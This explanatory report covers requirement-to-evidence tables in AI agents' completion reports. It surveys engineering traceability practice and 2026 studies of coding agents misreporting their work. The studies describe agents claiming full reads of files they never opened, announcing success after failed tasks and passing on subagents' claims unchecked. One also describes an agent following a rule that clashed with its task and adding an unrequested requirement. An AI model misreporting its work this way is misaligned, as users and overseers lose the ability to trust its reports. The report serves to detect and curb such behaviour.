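# Requirement-to-evidence traceability in AI agent completion reports

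## What is a requirement-to-evidence table, and where does the idea come from?

A requirement-to-evidence table is the part of an AI agent's final report that lists each requirement of a task with its status and the evidence for that status. The idea comes from software and systems engineering, where engineers have long kept tables linking each requirement for a spacecraft or medical device to the design, code and tests that address it. For agents, the table is meant to make it harder to report unfinished work as finished, and easier for others to notice when that happens.

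Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a spreadsheet export to a web application. The export must contain every column on the screen, it must cope with 50,000 rows, and the existing PDF export must go on working as before. One agent comes back with "Done. The export works and all tests pass." Another comes back with this:

| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| R1. The export contains every column on the screen | Met | Column test passed at commit 4f2a9c1 (tool call 31) |
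| R2. The export copes with 50,000 rows | Not verified | Largest file tried: 2,000 rows (tool call 34) |
| R3. The PDF export works as before | Met | PDF tests passed before the change (tool call 6) and after it (tool call 36) |

The two agents may have done exactly the same work, but a user who gets the first message can learn that the large-file run is missing only by repeating the checks or waiting for the export to fail on a big customer's data. The second message shows that the run is missing, and each row marked as met names something the user can look up.

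In this report, an agent is a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop, which Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* gives as the simplest definition. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and selects the next action, repeating this until it stops. Because the model only produces text, the software around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls and can record them independently of what the model writes.

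The execution record, also called a trace, trajectory or transcript, is the stored sequence of tool calls and results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also counts the model's outputs and reasoning as part of the transcript. A transcript used as evidence can therefore contain both the model's claim that a test passed and the actual test output, and only the test output comes from outside the model.

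A completion report is the account an agent gives, at the end of a task, of what it did and what it achieved. The delivered state is what exists once the agent has stopped, including the files, the database contents and the running system. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent, which may end by telling the user that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A report contains an overclaim if it asserts more work or success than the available records support. The term applies regardless of intent, so it covers both an agent that misread a log and one that invented a result.

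Each row of the table starts from a requirement clause, a separately checkable statement of what the task demands, with its own identifier (R1, R2 and R3 above). The commit hash and the tool-call numbers are evidence locators, pointers precise enough to retrieve the evidence again. The verifier checks whether the evidence supports the stated status, and can be a person, a program or another model, but not the agent that wrote the report.

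### The engineering origin

A large engineering project begins with a requirements specification, and many people work from it before anyone tests the finished product. Along the way, some requirements get lost or change meaning, and developers add features that nobody asked for. Engineers address these problems with requirements traceability, which *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) defines as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement" in both directions, from its origins through specification and development to deployment and use. Later work often quotes this definition.

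They reached that wording after a year of empirical work with more than 100 practitioners, using focus groups, questionnaires, interviews and observation. They found that practitioners did not agree on what traceability was. Some defined it by its purpose, some by the technique for achieving it, and others by the information it should connect or the direction in which one follows the links. Practitioners also disagreed about why it kept failing, so a tool that solved one person's traceability problem often did not solve another's.

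Tracing forwards means starting from a requirement and finding the design, code and tests that came from it. If the code or test is missing, the requirement is unbuilt or untested. Tracing backwards means starting from a piece of code or a test and finding the requirement it serves. If there isn't one, somebody has built something extra. When the work was done by an agent, tracing forwards finds the clause it skipped, and tracing backwards finds the configuration file it edited although the task never mentioned it.

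Gotel and Finkelstein also distinguished between tracing a requirement before it enters the specification and tracing it afterwards. Most of the tools they reviewed dealt with the later stage, but most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from the earlier one, because nobody could reconstruct who had wanted a requirement or how several loose statements had become one formal one. An agent's task also usually starts as a loose statement, a paragraph or two in a prompt, which somebody has to turn into clauses. If the list of clauses is wrong, a table can trace every clause to a test and still leave out half of what the user wanted.

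The links are usually recorded in a traceability matrix, a table that matches requirements with the related designs, code and tests. NASA's *SWE-052*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires the project manager to trace in both directions. For software in classes A to C, the manager must maintain six kinds of link: from higher-level requirements to software requirements, from software requirements to system hazards, and from requirements to design, design to code, requirements to verifications, and requirements to non-conformances (recorded failures to comply). Classes D and F need fewer. NASA requires only the links to verifications and non-conformances in every class the rule lists, so a low-stakes project may skip tracing requirements through design and code.

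The handbook advises the team to create the matrix at the start of the project, give each requirement a unique identifier, list it only once, and consider including its text as well as its number. One team member should be responsible for keeping the matrix current. A requirement may need several tests, and a test may cover several requirements. An empty cell where a requirement should meet a test procedure indicates a gap in the tests. If tracing backward reveals an "orphan", such as a design element with no parent requirement, the team has to discuss whether the element is necessary and, if it is, add the missing requirement.

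An earlier revision of the NASA rule used the term "test procedures" where the current one uses "verification(s)". The wider term fits systems engineering practice, where testing is usually only one of four recognised methods of verification. A test operates the product under controlled conditions and compares measured results with an expected value. Analysis shows by calculation, modelling or simulation that the requirement holds, and engineers use it for conditions they cannot reproduce on the ground. Inspection means examining the item itself, for instance reading a drawing to see that a label is there. In a demonstration, somebody operates the product to see whether it performs the required function, without detailed measurement. An agent's evidence fits fairly easily into the same groups. The output of a test suite is test evidence, a calculation of worst-case memory use is analysis,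 a passage in a diff can be inspected, and a recorded walk through the new export screen is a demonstration.

### A link is not yet evidence

Traceability matrices tend to blur the difference between saying that test T7 relates to requirement R2 and saying that T7 shows R2 is satisfied. T7 can relate to R2 even if it failed, was never run, or ran on an older version of the code. It can also pass but check too little, for example if it tests 2,000 rows when the requirement is for 50,000.

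Tracing requirements to test cases ensures only that each requirement has a test case, but NASA's rationale for the rule states that it "ensures that each requirement has been verified for correctness during testing." NASA is more careful elsewhere in the same entry. Its suggested matrix for small projects has one column for linked test cases and another for verification status (passed, failed or not yet tested). In its guidance on test procedures, NASA asks projects to connect requirements to the "analytical and test evidence" that demonstrates their implementation, through connections that people can read and verify. Projects can choose the technical method, but NASA reserves the right to examine it for possible errors.

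Part of the confusion arises because links are useful on their own and easy to count. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), a report on a collaboration between the Blekinge Institute of Technology and a large telecommunications company, describes links between requirements and test cases as necessary for measuring coverage, the share of requirements that have a test. Early in a project, when few tests have run, a project manager needs that number to see whether any requirements have been forgotten. At delivery, coverage doesn't show whether the requirements have been met, since a project can reach 100% coverage with every test failing.

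The table's value in a completion report depends on whether it gives evidence or only links. An agent that writes "R2: see the export tests" has given a link. To give evidence, it has to cite a particular run of those tests, on the version it is handing over, with a result that would have been different if R2 were not met. A table of links is better than "Done" because it shows which clauses the agent considered, but the user still has only the agent's word that the work succeeded.

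### What is known about the practice among engineers

*Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed, 2015) reports the best-known experiment on traceability. The 71 participants redid real maintenance tasks from two third-party software projects. They did half of the tasks with trace links from requirements to code and half without, and sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less than understanding what to change. With the links, they were on average 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions.

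Those are large effects, and they come from a controlled comparison, but the experiment measured how well people find their way around unfamiliar code. Nobody in the study used the links to decide whether an earlier developer's claim to have met a requirement was true, which is what the reader of an agent's report needs to do. The result supports the idea that explicit links help people who take over someone else's work, but it provides little evidence about whether those who record the links do so honestly or accurately.

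*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) summarises a follow-up to the laboratory work, in which Mäder and Patrick Rempel studied medium to large open-source projects. They scored each component by how far the existing links supported a given development activity and compared the score with the number of defects. Mäder concludes that traceability significantly affects the defect rate. A later analysis by Rempel and Mäder of 24 open-source projects also found that components with more complete links had fewer defects. Both studies are observational, so the causal wording deserves some caution. Developers who record links may also write better tests and review each other's code, and this general care may explain the lower defect counts more than the links do.

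The results are much worse when engineers prepare matrices for an outside examiner. Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, examined the traceability information in 10 submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to judge the products' safety in reasonable time. They write that weak traceability information casts doubt on a product when it should create confidence. Rempel's *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016) describes the same analysis in more detail. Every submission attempted to follow the agency's guidance, but almost every one had serious deficiencies: missing paths, missing links, redundant links, and links at such an awkward level of detail that a reader could hardly tell why each was there.

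Rempel's explanation is that projects rarely plan their tracing and instead do it ad hoc, often as an afterthought. The people who enter the links make mistakes that often go unnoticed, and even good links become outdated as the software changes. The organisers of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, described the same gap between prescribed and delivered traceability in the car, aviation, medical and space industries. These accounts are not independent, because Mäder supervised Rempel's research and co-organised the seminar, and the accounts draw at least partly on the same material. Ten submissions is also a small sample. Still, the companies behind them filed defective matrices despite having a strong commercial reason to satisfy the examiner.

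### What carries over to agents

The form carries over almost unchanged, with one row for each clause, a stable identifier, visible gaps, and tracing in both directions. Going out of date is less of a problem, since an agent's table describes one task at handover and nobody has to maintain it for years. Agents also have an advantage over most engineering teams because a harness can record and number every command and its output before the agent starts to write. An engineer filling in a matrix at the end of a project has to reconstruct what somebody ran months earlier.

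An agent's table is weaker on timing because the agent writes its completion report at the end. Unless something forces an earlier start, the table is an afterthought of the kind Rempel describes, and the agent words the requirements after it is clear which ones went badly. NASA's advice to create the matrix at the beginning has a rough counterpart in agent design. For long coding jobs, Anthropic has used one agent to break a product specification into a task list and a second to implement the tasks one feature at a time, so the list is fixed before the work begins.

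The largest difference is the effort of filling in the table. Gotel and Finkelstein found that the people who could record requirements information saw too little benefit for the work involved, treated the task as an optional extra, and often lacked the time and staff for it. Later researchers named this the traceability benefit problem, because the engineers best placed to record a link get nothing out of it. An agent removes the problem because it can fill in forty rows in less than a minute and doesn't put the job off.

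Yet the effort of filling in the matrix probably did some good as well. An engineer who has to enter a result for R2 must find and open the test report, and may then notice that the test stopped at 2,000 rows. To enter a false result, the engineer must either skip that work or knowingly write something untrue in a document that colleagues can trace back to a named person. None of the studies above measured this effect, and the FDA submissions show that it was never strong enough to guarantee a sound matrix. But a completed row was at least some sign that a person had looked at the evidence.

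A row completed by an agent doesn't show that the agent checked the requirement. A model that can write "Done" without checking can also write forty rows without checking, each with a plausible test name, and the effort is nearly the same whether or not the tests ran. The work that the matrix's author used to do now falls to the reader, who has forty rows to verify instead of one sentence. How much the table helps the reader depends on whether its locators lead to records that the harness made, and on whether anyone follows them.

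## How often do agents report more than they did, and in what ways?

Two 2026 studies compared coding agents' reports with the execution records, and each found that more than a third of the reports contained a claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Rates in other research vary from 3% to 76%, mostly because researchers counted different things. The most common false claim is that something is finished or works.

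### Comparing reports with the records

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures overclaiming on long but feasible tasks with OverclaimBench, a suite of five file-review tasks. The agent has to audit the security of a billing service, review a cloud infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, check a collection of mathematical proofs, or plan a software team's next sprint from its backlog. Each task involves between 100 and 519 files. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with 20 runs per model and task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The files for every task fitted into the context window of each proprietary model (the amount of text it can take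 in at once).

A program then searched the recorded tool results to find which files each agent had seen. It counted a file as seen if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent, or if a subagent (another agent given part of the work) had opened it. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs.

Skipping files is not an overclaim, and searching for the risky parts of a codebase can be a sensible way to review it. What matters is whether the agent tells the user, and the prompts had asked every agent to report how it scoped its review. For the 774 incomplete reviews, a judge model read the agent's final reply and saved report next to the list of untouched files, and sorted the runs into three groups:

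- admission, where the agent disclosed that it had not covered everything (152 runs, 19.6%)
- omission, where it left the gap unmentioned without claiming a full read (213 runs, 27.5%)
- explicit overclaim, where it claimed to have read files in full that it had never opened (409 runs, 52.8%)

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, which gives their headline figure of 80.4%. An omission is not a false statement, so it is not strictly an overclaim. Explicit overclaims alone make up 52.8% of the incomplete reviews and 35.9% of all runs.

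Agents sometimes reported reading far more than they had. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and told the user that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", when it had left 46 unopened. In another run, Claude Opus 5 named the 74 proofs it had read line by line and told the user that the unread ones were the main gap in its account, so it can disclose unread work in a way the user can act on.

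These figures are probably too low because the standard was lenient. An agent that saw one line of each file could claim a full read without being counted as overreporting, yet only 19.3% of runs covered every unique line. The judge was consistent, with eight repeated judgments unanimous for 91.1% of the runs, but this does not show that a human reader would agree. The choice of tasks, however, pushes the figures up. The researchers designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, demanding reviews and may be much lower for shorter jobs.

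The second study, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), examined everyday work using SWE-chat, a collection of logs from developers who agreed to publish their sessions with coding agents. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that described work on a task. One author compared the claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They labelled a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it identifiably went beyond them, but not merely because a test was absent.

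Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those 162 contained two or more. The true share may be higher, because they did not count unresolved claims as unfaithful. The developers are early adopters who work in public repositories, and Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

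A larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), counted only the problems that developers complained about. It used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories for cases where a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of these cases, less often than they broke instructions (38.33%) or misread the developer's intentions (26.95%).

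That 22.58% is a share of complaints, roughly 3,600 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained one. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in about twice that share of reports, which suggests developers often don't notice a false claim or don't bother to object. The comparison is rough because the two samples only partly overlap and the methods differ.

Tang and colleagues found that complaints about agents misreporting their work made up a growing share of all complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints per user message fell. The share would grow even if agents wrote better code and kept misreporting at the old rate, so the increase doesn't show that they have become less truthful. It was also not statistically significant within editor-based or command-line sessions taken separately.

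### What agents misreport

Yang and colleagues based their classification on 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. These claims came from different material than the 435 reports.

| Category | Claims | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent announces complete or working results that the records do not establish |
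| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent gives a wrong number, action or check result |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presents a guess as the established cause, or states a wrong rule about how a tool behaves |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent credits real work or a real result to the wrong source, feature or version |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories. In the largest category, 110 claims overstated completeness, meaning the agent declared the whole job done when a required part was missing. Another 71 promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle. In the remaining 56, the agent had completed an intermediate step, such as a build or a narrow test, and took it as proof that the feature worked.

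Most of these agents had made real edits and run real checks, and few had invented their work. One reported "Done" after 225 tests passed and it pushed to the wrong repository. False claims in such reports are harder to spot because a reader who checks only some of the claims will find many that are true.

The 69.3% figure is probably too high as an estimate for all false claims. Users soon notice that a feature doesn't work, but they may never learn that the agent credited a test result to the wrong commit. Such a claim could enter the collection only if somebody challenged it.

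In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency to claim success in a different setting. They had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared the final reports with the builders' own records. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on building an agent from scratch and 3 of 19 on optimising an existing one. All nine contradicted reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

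Nine reports is a small sample, and a report that admits partial failure makes fewer claims that could be contradicted. Still, the result suggests that a reader with limited time should check the rows marked as met before those marked as unverified.

AgentSWE also shows how an agent could report its test results accurately and still mislead the customer about the product. In 11 of the building runs, the builder finished with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples it was allowed to test against. The agents delivered in those runs averaged 9.9 on cases the builder had not seen.

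Models differ in how they misreport incomplete work. In OverclaimBench, Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it explicitly overclaimed in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in only 8 of 82 but left the gap unmentioned in 54. Some reports with omissions were literally accurate, such as GPT-5.6-terra's statement that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" after leaving 85 unopened. A table with a row for each clause helps more with omissions than with explicit overclaims, because the agent has to give every clause a status but can still give a false one.

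### What the false reports cost

OverclaimBench planted one to four defects in each task, such as full card numbers in an API response or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%.

Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not, so the difference in misses comes mostly from unread files, not from the false claim itself. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to see. But their users knew that somebody had to look again, while a user who receives a false claim of completeness has no reason to check.

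Yang and colleagues followed 286 of the admitted cases in real sessions, from the original report to the last activity that dealt with the problem. Each took an average of 4.3 further user turns to handle, with a median of three. The agent's recorded response and execution time had a median of 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of the cases took more than half an hour, which raised the average to 12.71 minutes.

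Those minutes exclude the time users spent reading and thinking between messages. They include time spent finishing or repairing the work, some of which would have been necessary even after an honest report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, against 17.90% in a comparison sample, but the broken software may have annoyed them as much as the false report did. False claims that nobody noticed are missing from the figures, and those may do the most harm.

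### More thorough work leaves the reporting problem in place

If agents overclaim because they skip work, they should overclaim less when made to do more of it. Smyth and colleagues tested this with 1,200 further runs of six Claude and GPT models. They required the agent to delegate parts of the review to subagents in half of the runs and prohibited delegation in the rest.

Delegation made the reviews more thorough. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Explicit overclaims fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

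With delegation, misleading reports fell from about 46% to just over 30% of all runs, so users were better off. This was because there were fewer gaps to misreport; agents were no more likely to admit the gaps that remained. The rise to 93.8% is weaker evidence that delegation makes reporting worse, because the reviews that stay incomplete despite the extra help may be unusual. Claude Opus 5, for instance, had only six such reviews.

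One possible mechanism is that the lead agent passes on its subagents' claims unchecked. Smyth and colleagues quote a statement in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (the document on testing published with a model) that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They add that Anthropic's cards for other Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and that OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its card for GPT-5.6.

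Among incomplete reviews in this experiment, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of model capability on misleading reports in either model family.

### Low rates, and why the figures differ

The lowest rate comes from customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a simulation in which agents change flights, process returns and troubleshoot phones. A program judges each run by comparing the final state with the one the task required. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (35.6%), the agent's closing message announced a success. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom.

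In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check whether a fix worked. Advani suggests that this independent check suppresses false success, but treats this as a hypothesis because the 3% rests on 15 cases in a single domain that also differs from the others in other ways. If the hypothesis is right, agents may avoid claiming false success when somebody else can see the result, or the customer may tell them that the phone still doesn't work. The second explanation would mean that agents report more accurately when they have better information, whether or not anyone could catch them.

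Agents also have few chances to overclaim when tasks are easy for them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents short tasks in small web applications and scored the results with hidden tests. The agents passed 98.2% of the tests when the repository had no file of coding rules. Dhuri counted an overclaim only if an agent claimed completion while fewer than half of the hidden tests passed, which could rarely happen at that pass rate.

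Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, behaved differently when given a one-page rules file. It followed a rule that clashed with the task and added a requirement nobody had asked for. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but most of the hidden tests failed. Its own tests did pass, so whether these reports are overclaims depends on which records one counts. The 11 steps are not independent failures, because they come from only four repositories, where later steps inherited earlier mistakes.

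The table below sets the main figures side by side.

| Source | What counts | Counted among | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Agent claims a full read with files unopened | 1,140 runs | 35.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one claim contradicted or unsupported by the records | 435 work reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Developer objects to a misreport | 16,118 episodes of objection | 22.6% |
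| Advani, tau2-bench | Closing message announces success after a failed task | 1,730 failed runs | 35.6% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Agent records "success" after a failed task | 1,879 failed runs | 75.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Final report contradicted by the builder's records | 61 final reports | 14.8% |
| Dhuri | Completion claimed with most hidden tests failing | 36 Codex CLI steps with the rules file | 30.6% |

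The rate of false successes depends most on the choice of denominator. Advani's 616 false successes are 35.6% of the failed runs but 6.2% of all runs, because the agents usually succeeded. A user who receives a message announcing success needs a third figure, the share of such messages that are false. That share depends on how often the agent fails at that kind of task and how often it reports those failures as successes.

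The 75.8% is the least representative figure. It comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment and music apps, where some agents write a success or failure status to a database when they stop. Advani excluded runs that ended without a status, as well as agent designs that always write "success". The models are old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Rates vary widely between models even within one benchmark. On tau2-bench, they range from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

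Reported rates also depend on what each study counts as a false claim. Smyth and colleagues compare the report with what the agent had seen, so the agent had the information to get the claim right. Advani compares the closing message with the final state of the system, so an agent that misunderstood the customer and mistakenly concluded it had finished counts the same as one that skipped the last step. Yang and colleagues count a report as unfaithful if any claim in it fails, and the reports they used to test their detector contained nearly six checkable claims on average. Under that standard, each added claim, such as another row in a table, is another chance for the report to fail.

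### Why agents overclaim

The leading explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader relies on the final message, an agent that falsely claims to have finished can score as well as one that did, and an agent that admits a gap may score lower. This matters little on easy tasks, where agents generally do the work they claim, but it matters more on long, tedious tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming it is done.

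The most direct evidence of the cause comes from OpenAI, which, as Smyth and colleagues report, attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI could examine the training, which outsiders cannot, but its account covers only one model, and that model is its own. Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) extends the diagnosis to frontier agents in general, describing them as optimising for apparent success and overselling incomplete work. OverclaimBench measures the behaviour he describes, but Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes it.

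Experiments on related problems show that this mechanism can operate. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Smyth and colleagues, found that training on human ratings can make models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to simulate the environments in which agents act. During training, it began adding assurances of success to its simulated tool results, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the simulation more accurate. Neither case involves an agent's completion report.

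OpenAI responded to o3's misleading reports by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. The training evidently did not solve the problem. It may have reduced it, but nobody has published a comparison with the same models trained without it. The training also rewarded models for admitting that a task was impossible, which is different from admitting that they stopped reading.

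Smyth and colleagues offer a second account, in which no grader ever rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did what they reported, a habit of reporting only completed work would have earned the same reward as a habit of always claiming completion. A model could have learned either habit, and the difference would appear only later, on longer tasks. This account fits the OverclaimBench results as well as the first does. Telling the two apart would probably require access to the training records.

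The evidence on task difficulty is mixed. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks, as both accounts would predict. But in AppWorld, Advani found false success in 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% of those on the hardest. Both findings can hold, because cheating and false success are different measures, and an agent that fails an easy task may have seen fewer signs that anything went wrong.

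Some overclaims look more like errors of checking. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly without marking the change, then reported that it had checked the argument line by line. They suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory, though they call this an interpretation. Advani saw something similar in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasoned that the requested action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

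The table's effect should depend on why an agent overreports. An agent that believes its claim might notice the error while looking up the evidence, as an engineer filling in a matrix might. An agent that training has taught to look successful would try to make the evidence column convincing too.

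## How is the table built, step by step?

Before the agent starts work, somebody splits the request into numbered clauses and writes down what evidence will count for each. When the agent stops, it gives every clause a status and adds the evidence, a locator and the version of the work that the evidence applies to. It also lists any changes that serve no clause. A fixed rule then turns the rows into an overall status.

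Suppose a company has a web application with one page for current invoices and another for archived ones. A user asks a coding agent to add a button to both pages that exports invoices as CSV (a plain-text file that spreadsheets can open). The file should contain every invoice that matches the current filter, not only the rows on screen, with ISO dates such as 2026-10-07. Only people with export permission should be able to use it. The largest customers have 50,000 invoices, and their exports must take less than 10 seconds. Other programs read invoices through the application's API, so its existing responses must not change.

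### Before the work

A part of the request deserves its own clause if it could fail while everything else succeeds. Split this way, the request gives six clauses, each with the evidence that will count for it:

| Clause | Evidence that will count |
|---|---|
| R1. An export button appears on both the list and the archive page | A browser test that finds and presses the button on each page |
| R2. The file contains all filtered rows, not only the visible page | An export from a filter that matches several pages of invoices, with a row count |
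| R3. Dates are in ISO format | A test that reads every date column of an exported file |
| R4. Users without permission cannot export | A direct request to the server from such a user, which the server refuses |
| R5. An export of 50,000 rows takes less than 10 seconds | A timed export of 50,000 rows |
| R6. Existing API responses do not change | Responses saved before the work match those saved after it |

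R1 could be two clauses, since the button might appear on only one of the pages. A single row works if its status can show that half is missing, but two rows would be safer. Coding agents can load "skills", which are files of instructions for one kind of job. One published skill, mwillbanks's *Requirements Traceability Matrix*, forbids merging requirements when the distinction matters. It also calls for stable identifiers and a note of where each requirement came from. With that note, a reader can compare R2 with the user's own words.

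Filling in the second column early commits the agent to a standard before it knows which clauses will be hard. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* similarly advises users to name the test, benchmark or other output that will prove the outcome. Its advice is for Goals, a feature that keeps the company's coding agent working towards an objective over many turns. Filling in the column early also helps because the saved responses for R6 are easiest to collect before the first edit.

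The plan doesn't have to name files that nobody has found yet. *ECLoop*, a control layer for coding agents described in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026), starts with general conditions that the agent must establish before taking certain actions. It then ties each condition to particular parts of the program once those parts are known. Similarly, the R5 row can specify a timed export now, and the name of the test can be added later.

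The clauses should stay fixed once work begins, or R5 could become "large exports work" without anyone noticing. In one Anthropic system, the agent that wrote the code and the agent that evaluated it had to agree on what "done" meant before each stage of the work. One stage, the level editor of a game maker, had 27 criteria. Anthropic later dropped the stages because a newer model could work coherently for longer without them, but it kept the agent that wrote the product specification at the start.

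Every row in the fixed list also needs to start as unverified, so that a requirement stays open if the agent forgets it. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* describes a project to clone the claude.ai website, in which Anthropic's first agent listed over 200 features with test steps and marked them all as not passing. In the invoice table, every row would start as "not checked".

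On long jobs, the list can also get lost. Harnesses often summarise the earlier conversation to free up space, a step called compaction. In *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user describes this happening and asks for a fixed list of checks that survives every compaction. This is a single complaint, but it takes little effort to keep the list in a file where the agent can update the statuses but not the clauses. If the user changes a requirement, the old row should stay visible, with a note that a new one replaces it.

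### The five statuses

Each row gets one of five statuses:

- met: the planned evidence exists, applies to the version the agent is handing over, and shows that the clause holds
- not met: a check failed, or the agent did not build what the clause demands
- partly met: one part of the clause holds and another does not, and the row names both
- not checked: no check has settled the matter, because the agent ran none or the result was inconclusive
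- blocked: something outside the agent's control prevented the work or the check, and the row names the obstacle

The table must allow "not checked" as an answer because otherwise the agent has to guess. An agent that has written the export but never timed it has no basis for marking R5 met or not met, and it will probably choose "met" if training has rewarded it for apparent success. The difference between "not met" and "not checked" also matters to the user, since a clause that is not met needs more programming, while an unchecked one may need only a short test run.

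People who report test results made this distinction long before coding agents existed. The web standards organisation W3C defines five outcomes in its vocabulary for such reports: passed, failed, cannot tell, inapplicable and untested. Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner*, a manual page for a compliance tool, also lists "Not Checked", "Unknown" and "Error" separately from "Fail".

The invoice table combines W3C's "cannot tell" and "untested", because in both cases somebody has to run a better check. It leaves out "inapplicable" because an agent could use that status to get rid of the hardest row. The "superseded" and "out of scope" statuses in the skill by mwillbanks carry the same risk unless only the user can set them.

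An unchecked row should record what the agent did try. Copes, in *Verify the work*, gives a sample report which notes that nobody verified the browser's error message because it was outside that step. He argues that this admission is valuable because it lets the next person know what risk remains. An agent might mark every difficult row "not checked" and stop early. The overall status guards against this because an unchecked row keeps the task incomplete.

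### After the work

The evidence column gives the check and its result. Plannotator, a project that makes a review tool for agents' plans and code, points out in its guide to handoffs that "tests pass" is too vague. The reviewer can't tell whether the agent ran one small test or the whole suite. Plannotator recommends giving the exact command or the named automated job, with its result, and tying both to the commit under review.

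The simplest way to keep the results current is to rerun all the planned checks after the last edit. Even then, a commit hash identifies only the code. The time for R5 also depends on the machine and the database, so its row should list both.

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), of the software company JFrog, propose a way to make the locator and version harder to alter afterwards. When an agent's work ends in a commit, software attached to the harness would sign a statement naming the commit and the session logs behind it. The statement would include a digest of each log, a short code computed from its contents, so that any later edit would show. The paper describes a design and does not report it in operation.

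Their signed statement could support the table but not replace it. It has an optional list of the tickets the work addressed and a single mandatory result for the whole process, such as "COMPLETED", but no place for a status on each clause. They also note that a valid signature doesn't make the contents true, and that simply comparing fields can't settle whether code matches a requirement written in prose.

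The agent goes through the final diff and sets aside every change that doesn't serve a clause in the table. These changes may be harmless or even necessary, but the user didn't ask for them and should get the chance to refuse them.

The overall status is then complete if every row is met. Otherwise it is incomplete, and the report names the open rows. The agent's opening sentence must agree with this status, because Yang and colleagues found that agents most often go wrong in the overall claim. A program can apply the rule, so the agent can't describe four met rows out of six as "essentially done".

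Several published systems use a rule this strict. In the Anthropic system, a stage failed if any criterion fell below its threshold. Forward Future publishes a prompt for long Codex jobs that ends with a "requirement-to-evidence table". The agent marks each requirement proved, weak, missing or contradicted, and may finish only when all are proved. OpenAI adds that an agent which runs out of budget should summarise its progress and blockers, since reaching the limit doesn't mean the objective is complete.

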